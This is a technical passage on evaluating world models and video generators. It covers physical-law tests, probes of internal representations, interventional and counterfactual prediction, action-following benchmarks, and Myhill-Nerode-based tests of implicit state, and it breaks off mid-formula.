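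Cui and colleagues found that both leading models make different objects behave too much alike. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of the predicted difference between two objects that appears in the video. The median was 0.168 for MiniMax-H3 and 0.330 for Seedance 2.5. At these medians, an object that should, by physical law, take twice as long as another takes only 1.12 times as long in MiniMax-H3's videos and 1.26 times as long in Seedance 2.5's. A viewer might well be satisfied, because the faster object is still faster.

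*PVBench* (2026) also measures individual objects, and its results suggest that generators are better at depicting motion than at following the physical laws that govern it. Two video models, LingBot-Video and SANA-Video 2.0, have average scores of about 3 out of 5 for kinematics (position, speed and acceleration) and about 2 for mechanics and conservation laws.

Measurement errors can make a correct video appear to break the law. If a ball drifts away from the camera as it falls, for example, a true ratio of 4 can be measured as 3.67. Cui and colleagues correct for this by estimating the ball's depth, which cut the error in relative depth from 12.5% to 4.6% on recordings where the true positions were known. The correction works for balls moving in straight lines in front of a fixed camera. Splashes and smoke have no single path to track, so testers usually need a reference film for them.

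Ratios also leave out the constants in a law. On the Moon, as on Earth, a ball falls four times as far in twice the time, although lunar gravity is about a sixth as strong. A world model with lunar gravity would therefore pass the falling-ball test, but a robot that used it to catch a ball on Earth would reach out far too late.

### Laws or similar cases

A model can pass all these tests on familiar scenes without having learned a physical law, if it has seen enough similar examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2025), using a two-dimensional simulator that let them set properties such as speed, size and mass. Suppose every ball in the training videos moves at between 1 and 4 metres per second, and a test video starts with a ball moving at 6. A model that has learned the law of uniform motion will keep the ball at 6, while one that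 copies the nearest training case will slow it to about 4.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that larger models still failed outside the range of their training data and produced videos that resembled the nearest training example. Motamed and colleagues cite a more hopeful result that video models trained on synthetic data learned specific laws when they had enough examples. The two findings are compatible if a model can reproduce a law within the range of its data but not beyond it. A planner or training algorithm that uses the model may well take it outside that range.

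Esmati and colleagues then asked whether video generators contain physical knowledge that their output doesn't show. They studied diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They ran this process backwards on existing videos, some of which showed impossible events, and recorded the model's internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

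The probe was right 81.27% of the time with the generator WAN and 71.36% with the latent predictor V-JEPA 2. A probe of the compressed video that WAN takes as input did no better than chance, so WAN's own layers must have made the distinction readable, although nobody had trained them to do so.

This result surprised people because earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. According to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), models that predict in latent space had made larger prediction errors on impossible events, while models that predict pixels had stayed closer to chance. That test used the models' own errors rather than a probe.

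Another study from June 2026, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues), casts doubt on the ranking. It compared a video generator, LTX-Video, with V-JEPA on pairs of nearly identical videos, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both videos right.

| Probe | LTX-Video | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| Stronger probe that follows the video over time | 83.0% | 95.0% |

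The generator is slightly ahead with the simple probe but well behind with the stronger one. Esmati and colleagues also averaged over all of a model's layers, while Punzo and colleagues used the best layer. Averaging puts a model at a disadvantage if it concentrates the relevant information in a few layers. Both studies are good evidence that video generators encode something about physical plausibility, but they don't establish that generators encode it better than V-JEPA does.

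A probe is a separately trained program, so it can show that a generator encodes this information but not that the generator uses it. A generator can therefore encode the information and still produce impossible videos. To test whether the generator uses it, researchers have to alter the activity inside the model and see how the video changes. Esmati and colleagues tried this by adding noise to individual layers, but they judged the effect with the same kind of probe.

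Recognising a violation is also easier than avoiding one. The probe only has to classify a finished video as possible or impossible, while the generator has to get the position and speed right in every frame. Training also does little to prevent some violations, because the usual training error is an average over the whole video. An object that covers 1% of the picture can vanish without raising the error much.

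If a generator sometimes produces a correct video, choosing among several attempts can improve its results. In *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026), generating four videos and keeping the one that a separate world model rated highest raised Physics-IQ scores by about five points. The generator can therefore produce more physically accurate videos than it usually does.

### When a violation matters

A physics test counts violations, but someone using the model needs to know which ones lead to bad decisions. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) treat errors of appearance, such as blurred textures or inconsistent lighting, as merely aesthetic, and errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before it hits the floor, as fundamental failures. This distinction is a reasonable first guess, but whether an error matters also depends on the task.

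Suppose a world model follows the law of friction exactly but has the wrong value for one table. The model uses a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the true value is 0.4. A sliding cup travels a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its starting speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot uses the model to choose the speed, the cup will stop at three-quarters of the intended distance. When the target is 10 centimetres away and the robot may miss by up to 5, the cup stops 2.5 centimetres short and the robot succeeds. When the target is 40 centimetres away, the cup stops 10 centimetres short and the robot fails. The model breaks no law in either case, so a test of laws would miss the error, and testing only the shorter push would miss it too.

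Khose and colleagues compared how often video models commit one kind of physical violation with how often robot policies built on those models succeed. Their software tracks each object in a generated video and counts how often one appears from nowhere or disappears without cause. On videos of a humanoid robot, Nvidia's Cosmos Predict2 had 0.109 such events per frame, and its successor, Predict2.5, had 0.210. Khose and colleagues then adapted both models to choose robot actions in LIBERO. The policy built on Predict2 succeeded 95.45% of the time, compared with 86.70% for the one built on Predict2.5. The difference was largest on long tasks, where the success rates were 89.6% and 69.4%.

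The agreement is encouraging, but as Khose and colleagues say, it involves only one pair of models, and a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time. It also depends on the choice of videos and measure. On the AgiBot videos, which show a two-armed robot in a kitchen, Predict2.5 had a slightly better overall score for such errors than Predict2 (0.682 against 0.699, where lower is better). A developer who had tested only on AgiBot would have expected the opposite result on LIBERO. Even on the humanoid videos, Predict2.5 kept objects in more stable positions than Predict2.

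In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, shifting the gripper mattered but shifting the background hardly did. For a robot arm, then, errors near the point of contact deserve far more weight than errors elsewhere. A physics score for the whole video doesn't weight errors this way.

### Engineering simulators break laws too

People who judge models only by their use can reasonably reply to all these tests that conventional simulators also break physical laws, yet engineers rely on them every day. Many physics engines treat objects as perfectly rigid, let them overlap slightly when they touch, and then push them apart with an artificial force. Real objects can't overlap this way, but robots trained in such simulators can still learn to grasp cups.

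Even a simulation of a falling ball is slightly inaccurate. A common method updates the ball's speed and then its position at fixed intervals. With intervals of 10 milliseconds, the simulated ball falls 1.250 metres in half a second instead of the correct 1.225 metres, an error of about 2%.

The usual answer is that engineers know about these errors and can limit them. Halving the interval to 5 milliseconds cuts the falling ball's error to about 1.2 centimetres, and engineers can calculate that error beforehand. They can also choose how far objects may overlap and check whether the result changes. They have no such control over a video generator. Removing the noise in smaller steps may reproduce more exactly what the model has learned, but it can't correct anything the model learned wrongly.

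A generator's errors can also be very uneven across scenes. When Khose and colleagues compared Predict2.5 with Predict2 on 92 humanoid videos, Predict2.5 did worse on 56 of them, and a small group had the highest possible severity score. Many of these were scenes that Predict2 had handled well. A user can't tell from the average which scenes will fail this way.

Conventional simulators can also make inaccurate predictions. The 2% bound covers only how accurately the program solves its equations, so the equations or constants may still misdescribe the real table. A physics engine with the wrong friction coefficient could leave the cup 10 centimetres short, as the world model did. The physics engine is easier to correct, because an engineer can find the coefficient in the program, measure the real table and change one number. The same test can measure prediction errors in both kinds of simulator.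 Cui and colleagues cite GAUGE, an August 2026 benchmark that uses calibrated experiments to measure the physical fidelity of simulation engines and video world models.

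## Whether the model predicts the effects of actions nobody took

A robot choosing between two pushes needs to predict what each would do, although it will make only one. Researchers have no recording against which to check a prediction about a push nobody made. They can check it only partly against physical laws, because a model can follow the law of friction but use the wrong coefficient for the table. They have therefore begun to test directly whether a model's predictions change in the right way when the action changes.

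### Seeing, doing and replaying

Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of an outcome $Y$ among the cases where $X$ equals $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability when somebody sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the do-operator removes every causal influence on $X$ and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. For example, people carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make rain more likely.

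Yu and colleagues apply the distinction to world models. A model that continues a video estimates $P(o \mid h)$, the probability of future observations $o$ given the history $h$. A planner needs an interventional prediction, $P(o \mid h, do(a))$, which is the probability of those observations if the agent carries out a chosen sequence of actions $a$. Giving the model the actions as input doesn't guarantee such a prediction. Training on recordings teaches the model what followed when an operator chose those actions, and the operator may have chosen them for reasons the recordings don't show.

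A counterfactual is about a single episode that has already happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes it as replaying the same world with only one decision changed. Pearl's procedure is to infer the hidden conditions of the episode from what happened (abduction), change the action, and predict the outcome under those conditions.

Suppose a gentle push has just failed to move a cup to its target. A hard push on a fresh cup succeeds with probability 0.2, but whether it would have worked on this cup depends on why the gentle push failed. It would have worked if the cup stood on a sticky patch that stops gentle pushes early and hard ones at the target, but not if somebody had glued the cup to the table. Both explanations are consistent with overall success rates of 0.9 for gentle pushes and 0.2 for hard ones, so given only those rates, the counterfactual probability that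 a hard push would have worked could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Many datasets blur this distinction. *CG-World* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from computer-graphics projects, counts a branch as a strict counterfactual only if it starts from a recorded episode, keeps the outside conditions fixed, applies a different intervention and records the effect in that individual case. The dataset has 5,000 of these branches that change an action, such as the grasp position or the moment of release, and 5,000 that change a mechanism, such as friction.

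A planner needs only interventional predictions to choose its next action. Counterfactuals help assign credit or blame afterwards. *Look Back* (2026), for example, trains a world model to predict what other actions would have led to in the episode the agent experienced, which helps a learning algorithm separate an action's effect from luck.

### Two worlds with the same recordings

A model can fit every recorded episode and still be wrong about a new action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with two small constructions. In one, the recorded policy never takes one of the actions, so the data contain no information about its effects, as with the cup log that contains only gentle pushes. In the other, more surprisingly, the model can be wrong even though the data contain every action.

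In a hypothetical kitchen, half of the drawers are locked. An operator can feel through the handle whether a drawer is locked, but the camera doesn't show it. The operator pulls unlocked drawers hard and locked ones gently, so in the log every hard pull opens a drawer and every gentle pull fails. Two worlds would produce exactly this log. In World 1 the locks don't work, and a drawer opens if and only if somebody pulls it hard. In World 2 a drawer opens if and only if it is unlocked, regardless of the strength of the pull.

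| Drawer | Pull in the log | Result in the log | Hard pull in World 1 | Hard pull in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked (half) | Hard | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Locked (half) | Gentle | Stays shut | Opens | Stays shut |

In the log, the probability that a drawer opens given a hard pull is 1. If a robot pulls every drawer hard, the probability that a drawer opens is 1 in World 1 and 0.5 in World 2. In World 2 the lock is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

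A sensor that detects the lock would help tell the two worlds apart, as would an operator who sometimes picks the pull at random. A million more recordings of this operator would not help, because both worlds would produce the same data. Nor would a larger model, because the small one already fits perfectly. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, show that standard model learning fails in this kind of setting. They recover the correct expected rewards from ordinary recorded data, but only if the data contain enough indirect evidence of the hidden factor.

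The same ambiguity can arise without any operator. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a steel ball and a wooden one can look nearly identical until they hit something. More video of balls at rest helps a model draw balls but doesn't help it predict the collision. Passive data can still be useful if it varies in the right way, for instance by including many operators with different habits or many collisions, but the number of hours recorded doesn't show whether it has that variety.

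### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave this problem its classic form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. In simplified form, such a model is

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government does, $\varepsilon$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from the past. Lucas objected that $\theta$ isn't fixed. It reflects how people behave, and people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. If $\lambda$ stands for the government's policy rule, the model should contain $\theta(\lambda)$, and a new rule makes the old estimates obsolete.

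The relation between inflation and unemployment is the standard example. Suppose that for some years everyone expects 2% inflation, and that unemployment is normally 5% but falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expect. A model fitted to data from those years will predict that 6% inflation brings unemployment down to 3%. But if the government makes 6% inflation its permanent policy, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%.

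Random experiments would solve the drawer problem but not necessarily this one. If the government raised inflation in randomly chosen years, it would learn the effect of surprise inflation, but not the effect of a permanent policy, which people would come to expect. Testers therefore sometimes have to impose a whole policy long enough for others to respond to it.

Pedestrians adapt to how cars behave. If cars rarely stop for them, they wait at the kerb, and a world model trained on recordings of that street will predict waiting. Once a company deploys cars that always stop, people may learn to step out in front of them, and the model's predictions will be wrong even though it fitted the old street perfectly. This problem hardly matters for a robot pushing cups, because a cup doesn't adapt to the robot's habits.

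Lucas wanted economists to build models from quantities that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Mass and friction are the equivalent quantities for a robot.

### Measuring the effect of an action

Yu and colleagues define two measures. Both need a feature map $\Phi$, which picks out what matters in a trajectory, such as the position of the cup or whether it reached the target. The interventional prediction error is

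$$\text{IPE} = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\mathcal{Q}}\Big[d\big(\Phi(\hat{\tau}), \Phi(\tau)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a collection of test histories $h$ and action sequences $a$, $\hat{\tau}$ is the model's rollout, $\tau$ is what happens when somebody imposes the same actions in the real environment, and $d$ is a distance. The action-effect measure compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, from the same history:

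$$\Delta = d\big(\Phi(\tau^{a}), \Phi(\tau^{a'})\big), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = d\big(\Phi(\hat{\tau}^{a}), \Phi(\hat{\tau}^{a'})\big).$$

The closer $\hat{\Delta}$ is to $\Delta$, the better the model captures how much the choice of action matters. For the cup, take the probability of success as the feature and give both pushes equal weight:

| Measure | Reality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
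| Difference between gentle and hard pushes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interventional prediction error | – | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| The same error, testing gentle pushes only | – | 0 | 0.10 |

The last row shows how a narrow choice of test actions hides Model A's mistake.

The action-effect measure can also mislead because a distance has no sign. A model that swapped its predictions for the two pushes, giving 0.9 for the hard one and 0.2 for the gentle one, would still get a perfect 0.7. Testers should keep the sign of the difference or report the prediction error alongside the distance.

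### Ways to change the action

The most direct test returns the environment to the same state and takes a different action each time. This is easy in a simulator. *BranchDrive* (2026) groups simulated drives that start from the same traffic situation, so a tester can compare a world model's predictions with the simulator's result for each manoeuvre. The dataset comes with a warning that these drives are not evidence of exact causal effects on real roads.

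Branches are useful for training too. Demonstrations contain only actions an expert chose, but a planner has to score many that the expert would have rejected. To address this, *pico-WAM* (2026) added simulated branches to the training data, which improved the model's ranking of candidate actions. Control improved substantially again when the simulator's exact scores replaced the model's, so the learned predictions were still limiting the planner's performance.

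Without a simulator, a tester can at least check whether the model uses its action input. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends shuffling or hiding the actions. If the predictions stay equally good, the model isn't using the actions. A model can reach a low training error without using them, and *UWM-JEPA* (2026) explains why for latent predictors. Their training target encodes a trajectory that already contains the action's effect, so the predictor may be able to match the target without using the action.

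A sweep varies one part of the action in small steps. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) sweeps a car's steering input across its usual range, keeps the model's random noise fixed, and measures how far the predicted scene shifts sideways. The rank correlation between steering and shift was 0.81 for a diffusion model and −0.18 for a simpler regression model. The diffusion model's shift was large enough to detect in only 18 of 40 scenes, but it was in the correct direction in all 18.

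A model can predict the direction of an action's effect correctly but get its size wrong. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), a navigation model predicted turns of about 7.4 degrees for every 10 degrees commanded, a slope of 0.74 where a perfect model would have a slope of 1. Much of the error came from the action inputs supplied with the model rather than the model itself. The inputs described the path incorrectly, and correcting them raised the slope to 0.97.

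A round-trip test checks whether the scene returns to where it started when the model predicts the effects of a sequence of actions and then of the same actions in reverse. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) treats this as one of three consistency conditions for navigation. The other two are that doing nothing leaves the scene unchanged, and that two short moves have the same effect as the longer move they add up to. Li and colleagues used round trips to test their robot model's memory. After 20 steps out and 20 back, the first and last images differed by 0.243 with the memory and 0.411 without it.

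A model that ignores actions and repeats the first frame would get a perfect score on this test, so Li and colleagues did not use it to compare their model with others that follow actions less closely. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about round-trip scores for 3D geometry, which measured a model's self-consistency rather than its accuracy. Many real actions also can't be undone. If a robot pushes a cup forwards and then draws back its hand, the cup stays where it was pushed, so a good model should not return to the first frame.

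Replaying with the same random seed comes closest to a strict counterfactual. A video generator draws random noise at every step, so two rollouts differ even if the actions are identical. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) saves the noise from one rollout, changes the action partway through and reuses the noise. Abduction, or recovering the hidden conditions of the original episode, is exact because the model generated that episode from the saved noise. Anything the new action couldn't have affected should then look the same in both videos. The paper demonstrates the method only in a small grid world, and the method needs access to the noise, which a tester of a closed commercial model doesn't have.

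A model can use the same noise for both actions and still get the counterfactual wrong. Imagine two models that draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each cup. In both, a gentle push succeeds if $u$ is below 0.9. A hard push succeeds in the first model if $u$ is below 0.2, and in the second if $u$ is above 0.8. Both models give the correct success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. But if a gentle push fails and we replay the attempt with the same $u$, a hard push always fails in the first model and always succeeds in the second.

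### How current models do

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on paired actions. It uses 319 pairs of text prompts for real driving and robot-arm images. The two prompts in a pair differ in one physical detail, such as braking gently or hard, and neither states the result. A vision-language model checks each generated video separately, then checks the pair for different actions, physically sensible divergence, an unchanged background, and the right difference in outcome. The table gives pass rates in percent for five of the nine models.

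| Model | Videos checked separately | Average of the four paired checks | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |

The paired average is more lenient than it looks. A model that returned the same video for both prompts would score 25, because it would pass the background check and fail the other three. The four open models averaged 27.8, barely above that, so the outcome column is a better guide to whether a model predicts the effects of an action.

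The models did best when the change was easy to see. Across all nine, they got the outcome right for 40.4% of pairs that varied force, 14.2% that varied surface friction and 7.4% that varied an object's mass. A heavy block and a light one look the same in the first frame, so only the prompt indicates the difference.

Cai and colleagues stress that checking each video separately misses some failures, but their own figures suggest that most wrong pairs include at least one video with a fault of its own, such as not carrying out its instruction. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, the outcome was wrong only 8.3% of the time. The test also gives its instructions in text, so a model that misreads "gently" might still respond well to a force given as a number.

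Robot models that take numerical actions have a related weakness. Li and colleagues gave four of these models action sequences from successful and failed attempts, then scored how much the predicted change between frames differed from the real change, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WorldEval | 0.423 | 0.701 |
| WorldGym | 0.347 | 0.650 |
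| Ctrl-World | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Li and colleagues' model | 0.315 | 0.352 |

The last three models were almost tied on an ordinary image score, at 0.218, 0.220 and 0.215. That score does not show that WorldGym's error nearly doubles when the robot makes a mistake. Li and colleagues designed both the measure and the winning model, but all four models had the same training data, so the contrast within each row is informative.

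Interactive world models, which a user explores with movement commands, also follow commands unevenly. *WorldEdge* (2026) gives several of them the same commands on 60 walks through single rooms. The best, LingBot-World, produced movement that matched the command 62.3% of the time. Matrix-Game 2.0 had the smallest rotation error and the most consistent 3D geometry, apparently because its camera hardly moved. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), Genie 3 ranks first overall and first in physics for first-person exploration, but eighth at following actions.

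*OnlyAct* (2026) reports higher figures after adapting models to each environment with a small set of labelled clips. A classifier given only the generated frames identified the command 90% of the time in a maze game, 82% in Minecraft and 77% in simulated homes, where guessing would give 33%. *OnlyAct* also compares how well predictions for the true action and for other actions match the recorded future. This comparison needs no reset, so it works on real recordings, but it can't show whether the predictions for the other actions are right.

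Following a command is also only the start of an action's effect, as the rolling ball in WMEval showed.

### Building the model for the question

Thorpe and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from failures like these. They argue that nobody should expect one model trained to predict observations to answer every question about actions. They recommend that engineers start with a query that specifies the intervention, the task and the accuracy required, then build the simplest model that represents the variables the intervention acts on. A model of grasping may need to represent contact points and friction, while a model of pouring needs the liquid's volume and viscosity, but neither needs realistic lighting. They call a model "physically viable" if it supports correct reasoning about interventions.

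In their pouring example, a simulated robot has to pour half of a glass of unknown liquid into a second glass. It first makes a standard test pour. A program then simulates the same pour with many viscosities and picks the one that best matches how fast the second glass filled, how much liquid stayed behind and how much spilled. The robot uses this estimate to work out how long to tilt the glass, which is longer for a honey-like liquid than for water. The test pour is itself an intervention, made because the robot could not tell the liquid's viscosity by looking at it.

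To show that existing models fail, one study changed the hidden physics of scenes while keeping their appearance nearly the same. V-JEPA 2 planned how a robot arm should push a wall over, but its plan did not adapt reliably when the wall became concrete. GPT-5.5 was shown a picture of a ball on a ramp above a cup of water. It usually predicted correctly that a ball released from lower down would hit less hard and that honey would slosh less than water, but it often answered that the cup might tip in cases where the cup did tip in simulation.

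These tests are only limited evidence against the models. Nobody could tell from a picture how heavy the wall is, and "it might tip" is a reasonable answer when the weight of the cup is unknown. Thorpe and colleagues themselves recommend conditional answers in such cases. Their examples are illustrations without success rates, so they don't show how often each kind of model fails. The argument about identical observations still holds. If two walls look the same but need different pushes, a model that has only the picture must either be wrong about one of them or leave the answer open.

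The proposal is close to adequacy for a purpose, with the purpose stated as a question about an action. Its main gap is that nobody has automated the choice of variables, which Thorpe and colleagues call the central open problem. It also suits a single planned action better than policy training, where the model must predict the effects of thousands of actions that no engineer foresaw. For example, a pouring model that leaves out the strength of the glass becomes inadequate if the optimiser tries slamming the glass down to save time.

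### Resets, untestable claims and the choice of features

Real environments can't be reset exactly, so Yu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as carefully rearranged tabletops, simulated copies of real scenes and matched pieces of different recordings. But an exact reset is often unnecessary. If a robot picks its push at random each time, small differences between the cups average out. With 25 gentle and 25 hard pushes, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 0.1, which is easily enough to distinguish the true difference of 0.7 from Model A's prediction of zero, but barely enough to distinguish it from Model B's 0.5. Choosing actions at random is also unacceptable where a bad one could injure somebody.

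A deeper objection to strict counterfactuals is that nobody can observe them. If somebody pushed a cup gently, no number of trials reveals what a hard push would have done to that cup at that moment. Chen and Zhu give the example of a medical model that simulates how a patient's tumour would develop after different treatments. Doctors can observe only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Randomised trials can check whether the model is right on average about each treatment, but two models that predict the same averages may still differ in their predictions of which treatment would have saved a particular patient.

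A model used only for planning should therefore not have to be proven accurate about strict counterfactuals. Deciding whether a particular action caused an accident does depend on that accuracy, and anyone who uses a model for this should report the range of answers the evidence allows. That range is sometimes narrow. For example, if hard pushes never worked on any cup, a hard push would not have worked on this one either.

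Finally, somebody has to choose the feature map. Yu and colleagues say no universal one exists, since a robot arm needs object positions and contacts while a car needs lane positions and safety limits. They see this as a consequence of taking the model's use seriously, which is fair, but it gives whoever chooses the map a lot of influence over the result. If the only feature is whether the cup reaches the target, a model can get a perfect score while failing to predict that hard pushes crack the cup.

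## Whether the model has found the state behind the data

A tester who knows an environment's state doesn't have to pick out features, because the state fixes the probability of everything that can happen next, including whether the cup cracks. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures, so a good world model should make the same predictions after either one. If the histories lead to different states, its predictions should differ for at least some actions.

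Suppose two robots each have a shelf with five spots in a row, numbered from the left, and a cup on spot 1. Each push moves a cup one spot left or right, and the rules forbid pushing it off either end. One robot pushes its cup right once, and the other pushes its cup right, right and left. Both cups end up on spot 2, so a model that sees only the lists of pushes should make the same predictions for both from then on.

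A third robot pushes its cup right twice, to spot 3. The next push can go either way from spot 2 or spot 3, so a test of the next push alone can't tell these two states apart. A test of two pushes to the left can, because both are legal from spot 3, but from spot 2 the second would knock the cup off the shelf.

### Two tests from an old theorem

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalises this example to any sequences of symbols that obey fixed rules. Let $L$ be the set of all legal sequences. Two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if every continuation $x$ has the same status after both:

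$$s_1 \sim s_2 \quad \text{if} \quad s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L \ \text{ for every } x.$$

Equivalent histories form groups. The shelf has one group for each spot, plus one for all the illegal histories. If the number of groups is finite, a machine with finitely many states can check whether a history follows the rules, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state per group. So for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, although that continuation may be long.

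A tester can use this theorem to look for the states without opening up the model, by comparing the continuations that the model allows after different histories. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives two tests from the theorem. In sequence compression, the tester takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. ("Compression" here is unrelated to description length, which counts bits.) In sequence distinction, the tester takes two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

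A model needs to pass both tests. One that allowed every push after every history would get a perfect compression score and zero recall.

The usual test checks only whether the model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model that identifies the legal next moves exactly after every history has recovered all the states. But a model can be almost perfect on this test and have recovered nothing. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

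### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

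By ordinary standards the models did very well. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes generated by the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
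| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1.00 throughout.

They also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

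This matters when a driver takes a detour. When Vafa and colleagues replaced each turn with a random legal one 1% of the time, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At a 10% rate, it fell to 8%. A typical training route had about 40 turns, so at the 1% rate about a third of trips would include a detour, and the model seems to have failed on nearly all of those. The random-walk model did far better, completing 74% of its routes even when random turns replaced three-quarters of its own.

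The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' moves, the first produced a legal game 5% of the time and the second 97%. Strong players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow, so records of what they do have gaps like those in the log of gentle pushes.

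### Losing the place on a good map

Both tests look only at a model's output, so a failure could come from a bad map or from poor use of a good one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from that activity with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the model used this information, they replaced the code for the taxi's actual intersection with the code for one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was usually right for the new location.

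The model had trouble keeping track of its position. Its position signal weakened in situations that were rare in training, such as when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Other intersections then interfered with the signal, and the model produced turns that were legal somewhere else. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes, so the errors in the failing pairs came later. Artificially strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

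The compression test is also very strict. It samples 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any turn in any of them gets a probability below 1% after the other route. Suppose each continuation has 40 turns and each turn has a one in a thousand chance of falling below that threshold. The pair would still fail about 70% of the time, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the model treats the two routes very differently. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a check that avoids such sensitive thresholds.

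None of this changes the original conclusion about the shortest-route model, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity with the same accuracy.

Changing the training objective, like changing the data, can improve compression. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state, although Beckmann and colleagues found that this raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several future turns at once also improved compression.

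### Watching a model learn something new

The taxi tests examine a finished model on the task it trained for, while *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model learns a new task. The paper compares Johannes Kepler with Isaac Newton. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and can also be used to calculate things that Kepler's work couldn't, such as the force on a planet.

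A few examples never settle how to treat new cases, so every learner has to fill the gaps with some preference of its own. This preference is its inductive bias. If a model has found the state, its guesses about new cases should depend on the state. The inductive bias probe tests for this, and with a finite number of states it works as follows:

1. The tester decides which state the model should have found, such as the position of the pieces on an Othello board.
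2. The tester invents a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1, and then labels 100 histories accordingly.
3. A copy of the model trains on these examples, which is called fine-tuning.
4. The tester records the copy's predictions for other histories.
5. The tester repeats this with 100 invented tasks, using a fresh copy each time, and compares the predictions.

If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for history $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that $x$ leads to, the two scores are

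$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{P}\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{P}\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big].$$

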